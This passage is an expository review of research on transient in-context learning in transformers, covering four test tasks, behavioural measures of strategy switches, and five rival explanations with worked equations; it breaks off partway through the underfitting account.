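# Experiments that discriminate between rival explanations of transient neural network solutions

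## Transient solutions and how a switch between solutions is measured

A neural network sometimes solves its task in one way for part of its training and later changes to another, even though the data and objective stay the same. The earlier way is a transient solution. It dominates the network's behaviour for a while and then fades, while the training error keeps falling or stays flat. The switch is the period in which the later solution replaces it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these switches, but most fit the same training curves, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that change one condition and measure how the switch changes. These experiments require knowing which solution the network is using at a given moment, which can't be determined from the usual training measures.

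### Training and transformers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training loss measures how wrong its outputs are on the training data. It is usually the squared error when the network predicts a quantity and the cross-entropy when it predicts a label. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label. Gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, not on how the network computes them. A network that already labels every training example correctly can still lower its cross-entropy by raising its probability for the right label, for example from 0.99 towards 1.

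Nearly all the experiments on transient solutions use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer turns each item of an input sequence (each token) into a vector, and every position in the sequence keeps its own running vector, the residual stream. Layers read from this stream and add their results back into it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the two kinds of layer in these terms. An attention head at position $i$ reads the streams at that position and all earlier ones, while a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network, reads only the stream at position $i$. One block of a transformer therefore makes two updates:

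$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \sum_{h} H^{(h)}(z_1,\dots,z_i), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + \mathrm{MLP}(z_i).$$

Inside an attention head, the current position produces a "query" vector and every readable position produces a "key" vector. The head scores each key by its dot product with the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of "value" vectors from those positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads as routing information between positions and MLP layers as processing what has arrived. The residual-stream vectors have the same length, the embedding size, at every layer, so all the layers share one channel of fixed width.

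A trained language model can often solve an unfamiliar task from a few worked examples, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning (ICL). In-weights learning (IWL) is the ordinary kind, where the model answers using associations that gradient descent has stored in its weights.

### The first observation

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a task that a network can solve in two ways. They used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 classes of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each input is eight image-label pairs followed by a query image, and the transformer must supply the query's label. In a "bursty" sequence, three of the eight pairs come from the query's class. Three more come from a single distractor class, so the network can't succeed just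 by choosing the most common label. Each class keeps the same integer label throughout training. A network can therefore find the matching image in the context and copy its label (ICL), or ignore the context and recall the label from its weights (IWL).

Chan and colleagues noticed that some of their models lost an early bias towards ICL when part of the training data was not bursty. ICL can't answer a query whose class is missing from the context, so those sequences require another method. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) removed this cause in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by making every training sequence bursty. They trained a 12-layer transformer with an embedding size of 64 on 1,600 classes for up to 50 million steps. The earlier work had stopped at 500,000, before ICL peaked. Accuracy on a test that only ICL can pass rose, peaked and then decayed,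 while accuracy on a test that only IWL can pass rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. ICL decayed even though it already solved the whole training task, with 100 per cent accuracy on the training sequences.

Repetition of whole sequences can't account for this. Singh and colleagues count more than $10^{27}$ possible training sequences, and 50 million batches of 32 cover only 1.6 billion of them. The effect doesn't depend on images either. When they replaced the characters with clusters of word vectors from the LLaMA language models, ICL still faded wherever it had appeared. From some random starting weights it never appeared. Two years later *Softmax $\geq$ Linear* (2025) reported the same rise and slow decline in a synthetic classification task with five classes and 30 examples per input. Grokking is a switch in the other direction, from memorising to generalising.

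### Four test tasks

Most tests of the rival explanations use one of four artificial setups that share a design, which *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes in general form. The experimenter draws a finite number of tasks from a broad distribution, trains the network only on sequences from those tasks, and then tests it on both the same tasks and new ones from the distribution. The number of distinct training tasks is the task diversity. A network can succeed in training by memorising the training tasks or by learning a method that works on any task from the distribution.

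*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller version of the Omniglot classification task just described. The researchers cut the transformer to two attention layers with no MLP layers, and the context to two image-label pairs. They flipped and rotated the characters to get 12,800 classes, and fed in image vectors from a fixed, separately trained image network. ICL still rises and fades in this version, and two layers are few enough for researchers to trace what each one does.

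*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) replaces images with random 63-component vectors, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. An input contains 100 labelled items, drawn from a fixed pool of $K$ item-label pairs ($K$ is the task diversity), followed by a copy of one of those items without its label. A network with one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP must predict the missing label. Nguyen and Reddy measure ICL by testing on items from outside the pool, and IWL by testing on a pool item that has no labelled copy in the context. ICL was transient here too when weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, acted more strongly on the attention layer than on the MLP.

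In-context linear regression comes from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). A task is a hidden vector $\mathbf w$, and an input is a series of examples $(\mathbf x_j, y_j)$, where $y_j$ is $\mathbf w^\top \mathbf x_j$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The transformer has to predict each $y$ from the examples before it. In the standard setting, $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf w$ have eight components and an input has 16 examples. Before training, the experimenter draws $M$ task vectors from a normal distribution, then trains the transformer only on those. The number $M$ is called the task diversity.

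The attraction of this task is that the best possible predictors have exact formulas. Suppose that $\mathbf w$ could be any vector from the normal distribution. The best estimate of it from the examples so far, with their inputs stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their targets in $\mathbf y$, is then ridge regression:

$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{ridge}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf y.$$

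This is ordinary least squares with a slight pull towards zero, and it contains no trace of the training tasks. Suppose instead that $\mathbf w$ must be one of the $M$ training tasks $\mathbf w_1,\dots,\mathbf w_M$. The best estimate is then an average of those tasks, in which each one counts according to how well it fits the examples:

$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{m} p_m \mathbf w_m}{\sum_{m} p_m}, \qquad p_m = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf w_m^\top \mathbf x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

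dMMSE stands for discrete minimum mean squared error. In either case, the prediction for the new $\mathbf x$ is $\hat{\mathbf w}^\top \mathbf x$.

A one-dimensional example shows how ridge and dMMSE differ. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 and there are only two training tasks, with slopes 1 and −1. The context holds one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, which a new task with slope 2 might produce. Ridge estimates a slope of $2/1.25 = 1.6$. dMMSE gives the slope of 1 a weight of $e^{-2}$ and the slope of −1 a weight of $e^{-18}$, so its estimate is almost exactly 1. Three more identical examples raise ridge's estimate to 1.88, but dMMSE's stays at 1 however many are added. dMMSE is more accurate on the training tasks. Given $x = 1$ and $y = 1$ from the task with slope 1, ridge estimates 0.8 and dMMSE almost exactly 1.

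Raventós and colleagues point out that dMMSE has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so the training objective favours it at every finite task diversity. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call the consequence a paradox, because a network that minimised its training loss would treat every input as one of the training tasks, so a network that handles new tasks well must have failed to minimise it. The Omniglot case is different because ICL already gives the right label on every training sequence. In regression, the late solution, dMMSE, has a lower training loss than ridge, but the gap shrinks as task diversity grows, because with enough tasks the two are nearly identical.

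*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the fourth task, which uses Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process that moves between a fixed set of states, here ten, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A table of these probabilities, the transition matrix $T$, defines the chain. The experimenter draws up to 2,048 random matrices, and each training sequence comes from one of the chains they define. A two-layer transformer has to predict the next state at every step. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) uses the same task and compares the network with four ideal predictors, which differ in whether they use single states or neighbouring pairs and in whether they rely on memorised chains. The names in brackets are the ones Park and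 colleagues use for closely matching algorithms.

| Predictor | What it takes from the context | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen (Uni-Inf) | How often each state occurred | Uses those frequencies directly |
| 2-Gen (Bi-Inf) | How often each state followed each other state | Uses the transitions observed from the current state |
| 1-Mem (Uni-Ret) | How often each state occurred | Averages the training chains' transition probabilities, weighted by how well each chain's long-run frequencies fit |
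| 2-Mem (Bi-Ret) | How often each state followed each other state | Averages the same probabilities, weighted by how well each chain's transitions fit |

Park and colleagues write the memorising predictors as

$$p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) \propto \sum_n p_n\, L_n\, T_n[x_{t-1},x_t],$$

where $p_n$ is the share of training sequences that come from chain $n$. For 2-Mem, $L_n$ is the product of the chain's probabilities for every transition in the context. For 1-Mem it is the product of the chain's long-run frequencies for every state in the context. The 2-Gen rule needs no stored chain: it divides the number of times state $j$ followed state $i$ by the number of times $i$ occurred, after adding one to the first count and ten, the number of states, to the second so that no transition gets a probability of zero. 2-Mem is the best predictor on the training chains and 2-Gen the best on new ones.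 The switch that corresponds to fading ICL runs from 2-Gen to 2-Mem, and it occurs at intermediate task diversity. Having four predictors rather than two makes this the richest of the tasks, since a network can also pass through the cruder single-state strategies on its way.

### Reading a strategy from behaviour

Accuracy on the training data does not show which strategy a network is using, because the experimenters designed the data so that every candidate strategy succeeds on it. In the Omniglot task, copying the matching label and recalling the label give the same answer to every training query, so either strategy, or any mixture of the two, scores 100 per cent. In regression and in the Markov task, the candidates differ slightly in training loss, but the loss can still fall smoothly while the mix of strategies changes, as Park and colleagues found for the error on training chains.

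To measure a switch between strategies, experimenters test the network on inputs it never trained on. They first write down the candidate strategies, then construct inputs on which those strategies give different answers. They give these inputs to copies of the network saved at successive points in training (checkpoints), with the weights frozen so that the network doesn't learn from the test. Plotting the answers against training time shows one strategy replacing another. A strategy here means only a rule that maps inputs to answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, two models with identical behaviour may carry out very different computations, so a behavioural test can't by itself identify the mechanism.

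Singh and colleagues use four such test sets in the two-layer Omniglot version. Suppose that during training character X always had the label 24, Y had 25, A had 3 and B had 7. The query is X in every row below.

| Test set | Context | ICL answers | CIWL answers | Pure IWL answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Training data) | X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | a guess | 24 |
| IWL | A 3, B 7 | a guess | a guess | 24 |
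| CIWL | A 24, B 7 | a guess | 24 | 24 |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

The fourth column covers context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), a hybrid in which the network uses its stored association between X and 24 only to choose among the labels in the context. The label 24 must appear somewhere in the input, but it doesn't matter which character is beside it. A network that passes the CIWL test and fails the IWL test must be using this hybrid.

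The two main rivals give different answers only in the Flip row. The context pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, the reverse of training, and then asks about X. A network using ICL finds the earlier X and copies its label, 25, while one using CIWL relies on its stored association and picks out the 24 in the context. Scoring considers only the two labels in the context and counts 25 as correct, so an accuracy of 1 means pure ICL, 0 means pure CIWL, and 0.5 means the two are equally strong.

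On these tests the two-layer network first moved towards ICL, and Flip accuracy peaked early in training. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, as Flip accuracy fell below 0.5 and towards 0 while CIWL accuracy rose close to 1. Accuracy on the IWL test stayed close to chance, so the late solution in this network was not the pure recall that the 2023 work had assumed. The main experiments in that work used only the ICL and IWL tests, on which a network that had moved to CIWL would have appeared to lose ICL without gaining much IWL. In an appendix, accuracy on the IWL test improved when the experimenters placed the correct label somewhere in the context, which hinted that the late solution was not pure recall.

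The choice of test can also determine whether a switch is visible, so two laboratories could study identical networks and disagree about whether a transient solution had occurred. The ICL test swaps in the labels 0 and 1, so the stored label isn't an available answer and ICL has no direct competitor. This test measures whether the ability is present, while the Flip test measures which strategy wins when both have an answer. In the 2023 appendix, Singh and colleagues trained networks on 12,800 classes for a comparatively short time and saw no decline on the ICL test but a clear decline on a flipped-label test. With 1,600 classes, accuracy on the flipped-label test never passed 0.5, which means that ICL was present for a time without ever dominating.

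Where ideal predictors have formulas, researchers can measure a switch more finely by the distance between the network's predictions and those of each predictor on the same inputs. For regression, Raventós and colleagues use the average squared difference between the transformer's outputs and those of ridge and dMMSE separately. During a switch, the distance to ridge shrinks and then grows again. For the Markov task, the outputs are probabilities, so Gibson and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. They average it over sequences from training chains and new chains in equal shares, because a match on familiar sequences alone would not show how the network treats unfamiliar ones.

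Wurgaft and colleagues combine two distances into one score. With $h$ for the network, $G$ for the generalising predictor, $M$ for the memorising predictor and $d$ for distance,

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

The score is 0 when the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 when it matches the memorising one. It is useful for mapping many training runs, but a score of 0.5 is ambiguous because the network may be halfway between the predictors or far from both by the same distance. Telling these cases apart requires the two separate distances. A related problem arises when the two ideal predictors resemble each other. Gibson and colleagues found that at high task diversity their network seemed close to both 1-Gen and 1-Mem, because both predictors stay nearly uniform over the states.

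Park and colleagues add two checks that don't require a match to an exact formula. The first shuffles the states of a sequence, which preserves how often each state occurs but destroys their order. If the network's predictions change sharply after shuffling, it must have been using transitions. The second detects memorised chains. They feed the network a sequence from a new chain and test whether its predictions are closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of newly generated random chains. If the network relies on the context alone, its predictions should be no closer to one set than to the other.

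Loss on unseen tasks is the simplest measure and needs no candidate predictor. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports a pattern in linear regression that it calls "forgetting". For task diversities from $2^7$ to $2^{11}$, the loss on new tasks fell until it matched ridge, then rose, and finished training between the levels of ridge and dMMSE. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Markov task. With $2^7$ training chains, the error on both training and new chains dropped at around 600 steps, then rose again on the new chains only. Such a rise shows that the network has become worse at new tasks, but identifying the solution it has changed to still requires a shrinking distance to dMMSE or 2-Mem.

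All these measures work only if the researcher has guessed the right candidate solutions. Joint trajectory principal component analysis doesn't require candidates. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) adapted it from molecular biology and neuroscience in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers at many task diversities, with one task common to all the training sets. Every checkpoint of every network then made predictions on the same 512 sequences from that common task, 16 per sequence, so a list of 8,192 numbers describes each checkpoint. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which these lists vary most, and plotting the checkpoints along those directions shows each training run as a path. One of the two leading directions tracked the difference between ridge and dMMSE, although neither predictor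 was used in the calculation. At low task diversity the paths ran straight to dMMSE. At intermediate diversity they bent towards ridge first and turned to dMMSE later, and at high diversity they ran to ridge and stayed there. The two leading directions account for only 27.5 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs, so paths that look close together in the plot may be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out.

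## Five explanations and what each predicts

Distances to ridge and dMMSE show when a network changes solutions, but not why. Explaining why involves at least four questions: why the transient solution appears first, why it fades, what determines how long it lasts, and why it never fades in some runs. In 2023 Singh and colleagues similarly treated the emergence of ICL, its fading and the long-run advantage of IWL as separate puzzles. An explanation can answer one question without bearing on the others, so two explanations that look like rivals may answer different questions.

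The table gives the answers of the five main explanations in brief. A dash means that the explanation has no answer.

| Explanation | Why first? | Why does it fade? | What sets the timing? | Why might it never fade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm pressure | — | The late solution has smaller weights | Strength of weight decay | The early solution has the smaller weights |
| Capacity competition | — | The late solution grows into shared room | — | There is room for both |
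| Kinetic | The network learns it faster | Needs a further cause | Relative learning speeds | It leaves too little error for the late solution to learn from |
| Bayesian | It is simpler | The late solution is more accurate | Loss gap against complexity gap | — |
| Underfitting | It contains the simplest components | The network learns the remaining components | Size of the remaining components | — |

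### Norm pressure

Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training objective. With $\theta$ for the list of all weights, $L$ for the training loss and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, training minimises

$$J(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Take an early solution $A$ and a late solution $B$. The late one has the lower objective when

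$$L_A - L_B > \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert\theta_B\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_A\rVert^2\right).$$

If both fit the data equally well, the left side is zero and the solution with the smaller weights has the advantage. This advantage is usually small. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and squared norms of 100 and 60, the penalties differ by only 0.002, so the solution with the larger weights would be favored if its loss were 0.003 lower. The idea is appealing partly because such weak pressure would explain why a switch can come long after the network has fitted its training data.

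The penalty also implies a rough timescale. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $r$ and weight decay $\lambda$, a weight that no longer receives any gradient from the loss is multiplied by $1 - r\lambda$ at every step, so it halves in about $0.69/(r\lambda)$ steps. For $r = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is about 6,900 steps, and halving the weight decay doubles the number of steps.

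The norm-pressure explanation comes from work on grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes two kinds of circuits for tasks such as modular arithmetic, memorising and generalising. The network learns the memorising circuits faster, but the generalising circuits are more efficient, meaning they reach the same loss with smaller weights, so weight decay then moves the network towards them. The paper assumes this difference in learning speed and lists its cause as an open puzzle, so norm pressure alone can't explain why the transient solution comes first.

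Norm pressure makes ICL fade only if the memorising solution has smaller weights than the ICL solution. In 2023, Singh and colleagues inferred that the ICL solution has the smaller weights, because weight decay preserved ICL in their networks. If they are right, norm pressure opposes the switch from ICL to memorisation in those networks, and something else must drive it. The effect also depends on which weights are penalised, so weight decay on the attention layers alone could favour memorisation in a network where a uniform penalty favours ICL.

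Explicit weight decay isn't necessary for grokking either. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without it, while their weight norm rose throughout training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* also accepts that grokking doesn't vanish completely without weight decay, and it treats the weight norm as only one of the constraints gradient descent may have to satisfy.

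### Capacity competition and capacity limits

Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the circuits for ICL and IWL compete for resources inside the transformer, such as the fixed width of the residual stream. If two circuits write in overlapping directions, each one's output is noise to the other, so one circuit can damage the other as it grows.

Nobody has yet turned this into a formula with quantities that an experimenter could measure in advance. The closest is the term $\alpha\lVert\mathbf a\rVert^2\lVert\mathbf d\rVert^2$ in the toy model that Singh and colleagues published in 2025, where $\mathbf a$ is the part that only ICL uses and $\mathbf d$ is the part that only CIWL uses. The term is zero whenever either part is zero, so it penalises keeping both but doesn't affect which one survives.

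The 2023 argument depends on a further assumption, that IWL is better in the long run. Singh and colleagues guess that the reason is softmax attention. An attention head that copies a label through a softmax never gives exactly zero weight to the wrong items, so they always interfere a little with the copied label. Recalling the label from the weights would avoid this interference and so lower the cross-entropy slightly, even when accuracy is already 100 per cent.

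A capacity limit is the maximum number of tasks that the network can memorise, even when it uses all of its capacity to do so. This differs from capacity competition, which concerns two solutions that would each fit in the network alone. A capacity limit would explain why a transient solution sometimes never fades, since above the limit there is no complete memorising solution to switch to.

Widening the network should distinguish between these explanations. If the solutions compete, a wider network has more room for both, so in-context learning (ICL) should last longer. If the network is at its capacity limit, widening it lets it store more tasks, so a generalising solution that used to persist should now fade.

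A limit and a race between solutions can also operate in the same network. Gibson and colleagues distinguish two thresholds of task diversity in the Markov task. Above the lower one, about 94 chains, the network generalises with 2-Gen before it memorises. Above the upper one, an estimated 7,000 or so chains, it never memorises. They attribute the lower threshold to learning speeds and the upper one to the number of chains the memorising circuit can encode.

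### The kinetic explanation

In the kinetic explanation, the order of solutions depends on how fast the network learns each one, and each solution slows the other by removing the errors that drive its learning. Nguyen and Reddy work this out for their classification task in a minimal model with two separate parts. The first is an MLP that sees only the query $\mathbf x$ and produces a score, or logit, $\phi(\mathbf x)$ from memory. The second is an attention head that compares the query with the $N$ items in the context and copies their labels $\ell_j = \pm 1$:

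$$z_{\text{ATT}} = w\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbf x_j^\top \mathbf x}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, \mathbf x_k^\top \mathbf x}}\;\ell_j .$$

Here $\beta$ controls how sharply the head picks out the matching item, and $w$ controls how strongly it passes on the copied label. The two logits simply add, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum into the probability of the label +1:

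$$p = \sigma\big(\phi(\mathbf x) + z_{\text{ATT}}\big).$$

The items are long random vectors, so $\mathbf x_j^\top\mathbf x$ is close to 1 for the matching item and close to 0 for the others. The matching item therefore gets a share $e^\beta/(e^\beta + N - 1)$ of the attention. With 100 items, that share is 1 per cent at $\beta = 0$, 60 per cent at $\beta = 5$ and 99.6 per cent at $\beta = 10$.

Both $\beta$ and $w$ start near zero. By expanding the loss around that point, Nguyen and Reddy obtain equations for how gradient descent changes them:

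$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}, \qquad c_1 = \big\langle \sigma(-\phi_+)\big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets mean an average over the training items, and $\phi_+$ is the MLP's logit for an item whose true label is +1. Since the two labels are symmetric, $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP by itself gives to the wrong label. The coefficient $c_2$ also depends only on the MLP and lies between 0 and 1.

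Under these equations, ICL develops slowly at first and then suddenly. The strength $w$ rises first, because $e^\beta$ is positive even when $\beta$ is zero. A positive $w$ makes $\beta$ rise, which increases $e^\beta$ and speeds up the growth of both. Both rates are also proportional to $c_1$. At the start of training, the MLP performs at chance and $c_1$ is 0.5. If the MLP later gives every item a logit of 4 in favour of the right label, $c_1$ is 0.018 and ICL develops about 28 times more slowly. The attention head has very little effect on the MLP's learning at this stage, because it has removed hardly any loss.

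Whether ICL appears at all is therefore a race. Nguyen and Reddy show that it forms if

$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,N e^{-\beta_0} \;<\; I_K(\infty) = 2\int_0^\infty c_1(t)\,dt .$$

The left side is the time ICL would need if the MLP never memorised anything, where $\beta_0$ is the starting value of $\beta$. The right side measures how much error the MLP leaves before it has memorised all $K$ item-label pairs. This quantity grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$ in their MLPs, so higher task diversity gives ICL more time to form.

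The inequality also defines the capacity limit exactly. If the MLP can't memorise everything, some error always remains, so the integral is infinite and ICL is certain to form eventually. Nguyen and Reddy found a finite integral for every task diversity they measured, from 500 to 50,000. Their network therefore had room for all the pairs, and its transition from memorising to generalising came from learning speeds.

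After ICL has formed, it slows memorisation in turn. The loss is then approximately

$$L \approx c_3\, e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda_w}{2}\,w^2, \qquad c_3 = \big\langle e^{-\phi_+} \big\rangle ,$$

where $\lambda_w$ is weight decay on $w$ alone. The factor $e^{-w}$ multiplies all the error that the MLP can still learn from, so at $w = 5$ memorisation runs about 150 times more slowly than it would without ICL. It continues, though, and $c_3$ falls as it does. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

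$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda_w}.$$

With $\lambda_w = 10^{-3}$, the balance is at $w \approx 5.2$ when $c_3$ is 1, at 1.7 when $c_3$ is 0.01, and at 0.09 when $c_3$ is 0.0001. ICL fades because the loss does less and less to maintain the strength that ICL depends on, and weight decay reduces that strength.

Without weight decay on $w$, the transient solution no longer fades in the minimal model, and $w$ keeps rising, ever more slowly. In this model, learning speeds therefore explain why the solution appears first and how long it lasts, but its fading depends on norm pressure, with the penalty concentrated on the attention head. Norm pressure isn't needed to explain the fading in regression and in the Markov task, because the memorising predictor has the lower training loss there and slow further training is enough for the network to reach it.

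Gibson and colleagues use a similar model for the Markov task, in which the network mixes the predicted probabilities of two subcircuits, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b .$$

The mixing weight $\vartheta$ rises when $a$ gives the true next state a higher probability than $b$ does. The gradient that reaches $a$ is scaled by $\vartheta$ and the gradient that reaches $b$ by $1-\vartheta$, so a small early lead grows, even if the other subcircuit would be better after full training. Slowing the generalising subcircuit, or speeding up the memorising one, should therefore raise the number of chains at which the network begins to generalise. If the cause is a capacity limit, the slowing should have no effect, because it doesn't change which functions the network can represent.

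### The Bayesian explanation

The Bayesian explanation starts from an ideal learner that spreads its belief over all possible settings of the weights and updates it with each example. Carroll and colleagues take the mathematics from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights can give the same function. After $n$ examples, the negative logarithm of the learner's belief in the region around a solution $u$ is, apart from a constant shared by all regions and some smaller terms,

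$$F_n(u) = n\,L(u) + C(u)\log n .$$

This is the free energy, and the learner favours the region where it is lowest. $L(u)$ is the loss of the solution. $C(u)$ is its local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity that is roughly a count of the parameters that the solution really uses. In an ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters that all matter, it equals $d/2$. (Carroll and colleagues write the LLC as $\lambda$, the usual symbol for weight decay as well.)

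For an early solution $u$ and a late solution $v$, subtracting the free energies gives the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_n(u)}{p_n(v)} = n\,\big[L(v) - L(u)\big] + \big[C(v) - C(u)\big]\log n .$$

Suppose that $v$ is more accurate and more complex. The first term is then negative and the second positive. The first grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only with its logarithm, so the learner favours the simple solution for a while and the accurate one afterwards. The odds are even when

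$$\frac{\log n}{n} = \frac{L(u) - L(v)}{C(v) - C(u)} .$$

With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 20, the crossover comes at about 19,800 examples. Halving the loss gap more than doubles that number, to about 42,600.

Carroll and colleagues apply this to ridge and dMMSE. With few training tasks, dMMSE is simpler and more accurate than ridge, so the model should learn it directly. At intermediate task diversity, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so the model should learn ridge first and then switch to dMMSE. With many tasks, the loss gap is so small and dMMSE so complex that the switch should not happen within any ordinary training run.

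One trade-off answers the first three questions. The fourth is harder. dMMSE has the lower loss at every finite task diversity, so the formula predicts that the networks will always switch to it eventually, but at high task diversity they stayed at ridge. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause could be a capacity limit, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent, but leave the question open.

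That last possibility is the explanation's obvious weak point. Gradient descent follows one path through weight space and doesn't compute beliefs about regions, and $n$ counts examples in a Bayesian calculation, not training steps. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the formula as a qualitative guide. The smaller terms it leaves out could also matter when $n$ is small. They may be essential for grokking, since the two leading terms don't describe a switch to a simpler solution with the same loss.

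Wurgaft and colleagues apply the same trade-off directly to the ideal predictors, without reference to regions of weight space. Their log-odds for the memorising predictor $M$ over the generalising predictor $G$, after $N$ training steps, are

$$\eta = g\,N^{1-a}\,\Delta L - \Delta Q, \qquad \Delta Q = \log 2\,\big(S_M^{\,b} - S_G^{\,b}\big).$$

$\Delta L$ is the amount by which $M$ has the lower training loss. $S_M$ and $S_G$ are the sizes of the compressed computer files that hold the code and data for each predictor. For $M$, the data include all the training tasks. The exponent $1-a$ reflects the diminishing returns of further training. The network's output should then be a blend, with a share $\sigma(\eta)$ of $M$'s prediction and the rest from $G$, and the crossover comes where $\eta$ is zero:

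$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta Q}{g\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-a)} .$$

As the number of tasks rises, $\Delta Q$ grows and $\Delta L$ shrinks, so $N^*$ should rise faster than in proportion to task diversity.

A practical advantage of this version is that the file sizes, unlike the LLC, don't depend on any trained network. But Wurgaft and colleagues have to fit the three constants $g$, $a$ and $b$ to trained networks, and the fitted values can reflect effects that the theory doesn't explain. For example, the fitted $b$ fell as they widened the MLP, which amounts to a weaker penalty on complexity, but they did not derive this pattern.

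### The regret account

Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, begin with prediction errors and arrive at something very similar. Their model combines an in-weights predictor $g$, which sees only the query $x$, with an in-context predictor $h$, which averages the labels in the context according to how closely their items resemble the query. With $\tilde x$ for the whole input,

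$$f(\tilde x) = \alpha(\tilde x)\,g(x) + \big(1-\alpha(\tilde x)\big)\,h(\tilde x).$$

The best choice in hindsight is $\alpha = 1$ for inputs on which $g$ has had the lower total loss so far, and $\alpha = 0$ for the others. A learner's regret is its extra loss compared with the best fixed choice. Common gradient methods make the average regret shrink towards zero, and Bryan Chan and colleagues use this to show that a learned gate can come close to the best choice without access to test data.

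The two predictors differ in how their errors shrink. After $N_x$ examples of a given query, with $m$ possible labels, the in-weights predictor can get within about

$$\frac{m-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log N_x}{N_x}$$

of the lowest possible loss. The in-context predictor needs no such examples, but irrelevant labels in the context leave an error that it can't remove. Take ten possible labels and eight labelled items in the context, four of them irrelevant. With the paper's other settings, the in-context loss can't fall below about 0.13. The in-weights bound is 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000, so the better predictor changes somewhere after the first hundred or two.

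This account belongs with the Bayesian explanation. The coefficient $(m-1)/2$ is the LLC of a table entry with $m-1$ free probabilities, and setting the bound equal to the loss gap gives the Bayesian crossover condition for each query. Working query by query adds the predictions that common classes should switch before rare ones and that input noise should prolong ICL by making recall from the weights harder. Bryan Chan and colleagues leave open the case in which both predictors can solve the task equally well, which is the original Omniglot puzzle.

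### The underfitting explanation

Turnbull and Simon dispense with the idea of two competing solutions. They replace the transformer with kernel regression, a method that predicts by comparing each new input with the training inputs through a fixed measure of similarity, $k$:

$$\hat f(z) = k(z, Z)\,\big[k(Z,Z) + \delta I\big]^{-1}\mathbf y .$$

$Z$ denotes the training inputs, $\mathbf y$ their targets and $\delta$ a constant that may be zero. In the regression task, each input $z$ is an entire context and its query, concatenated into one vector. The similarity measure stays fixed during learning, so no circuit can form or dissolve.

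Kernel regression learns the components of a target function in a fixed order. Each component has an eigenvalue, and as the amount of data increases, the method learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first. For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon study, the components are polynomials, and the method learns those of low degree first. The target here is dMMSE, because it minimises the training loss.

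The component of degree one is the average training task $\hat{\boldsymbol\mu}$ applied to the query $\mathbf x$. The next that matters has degree three, as it multiplies a target $y_j$, an input $\mathbf x_j$ and the query. With $J$ examples in the context and $d$ components in each input vector, the predictor up to this point is

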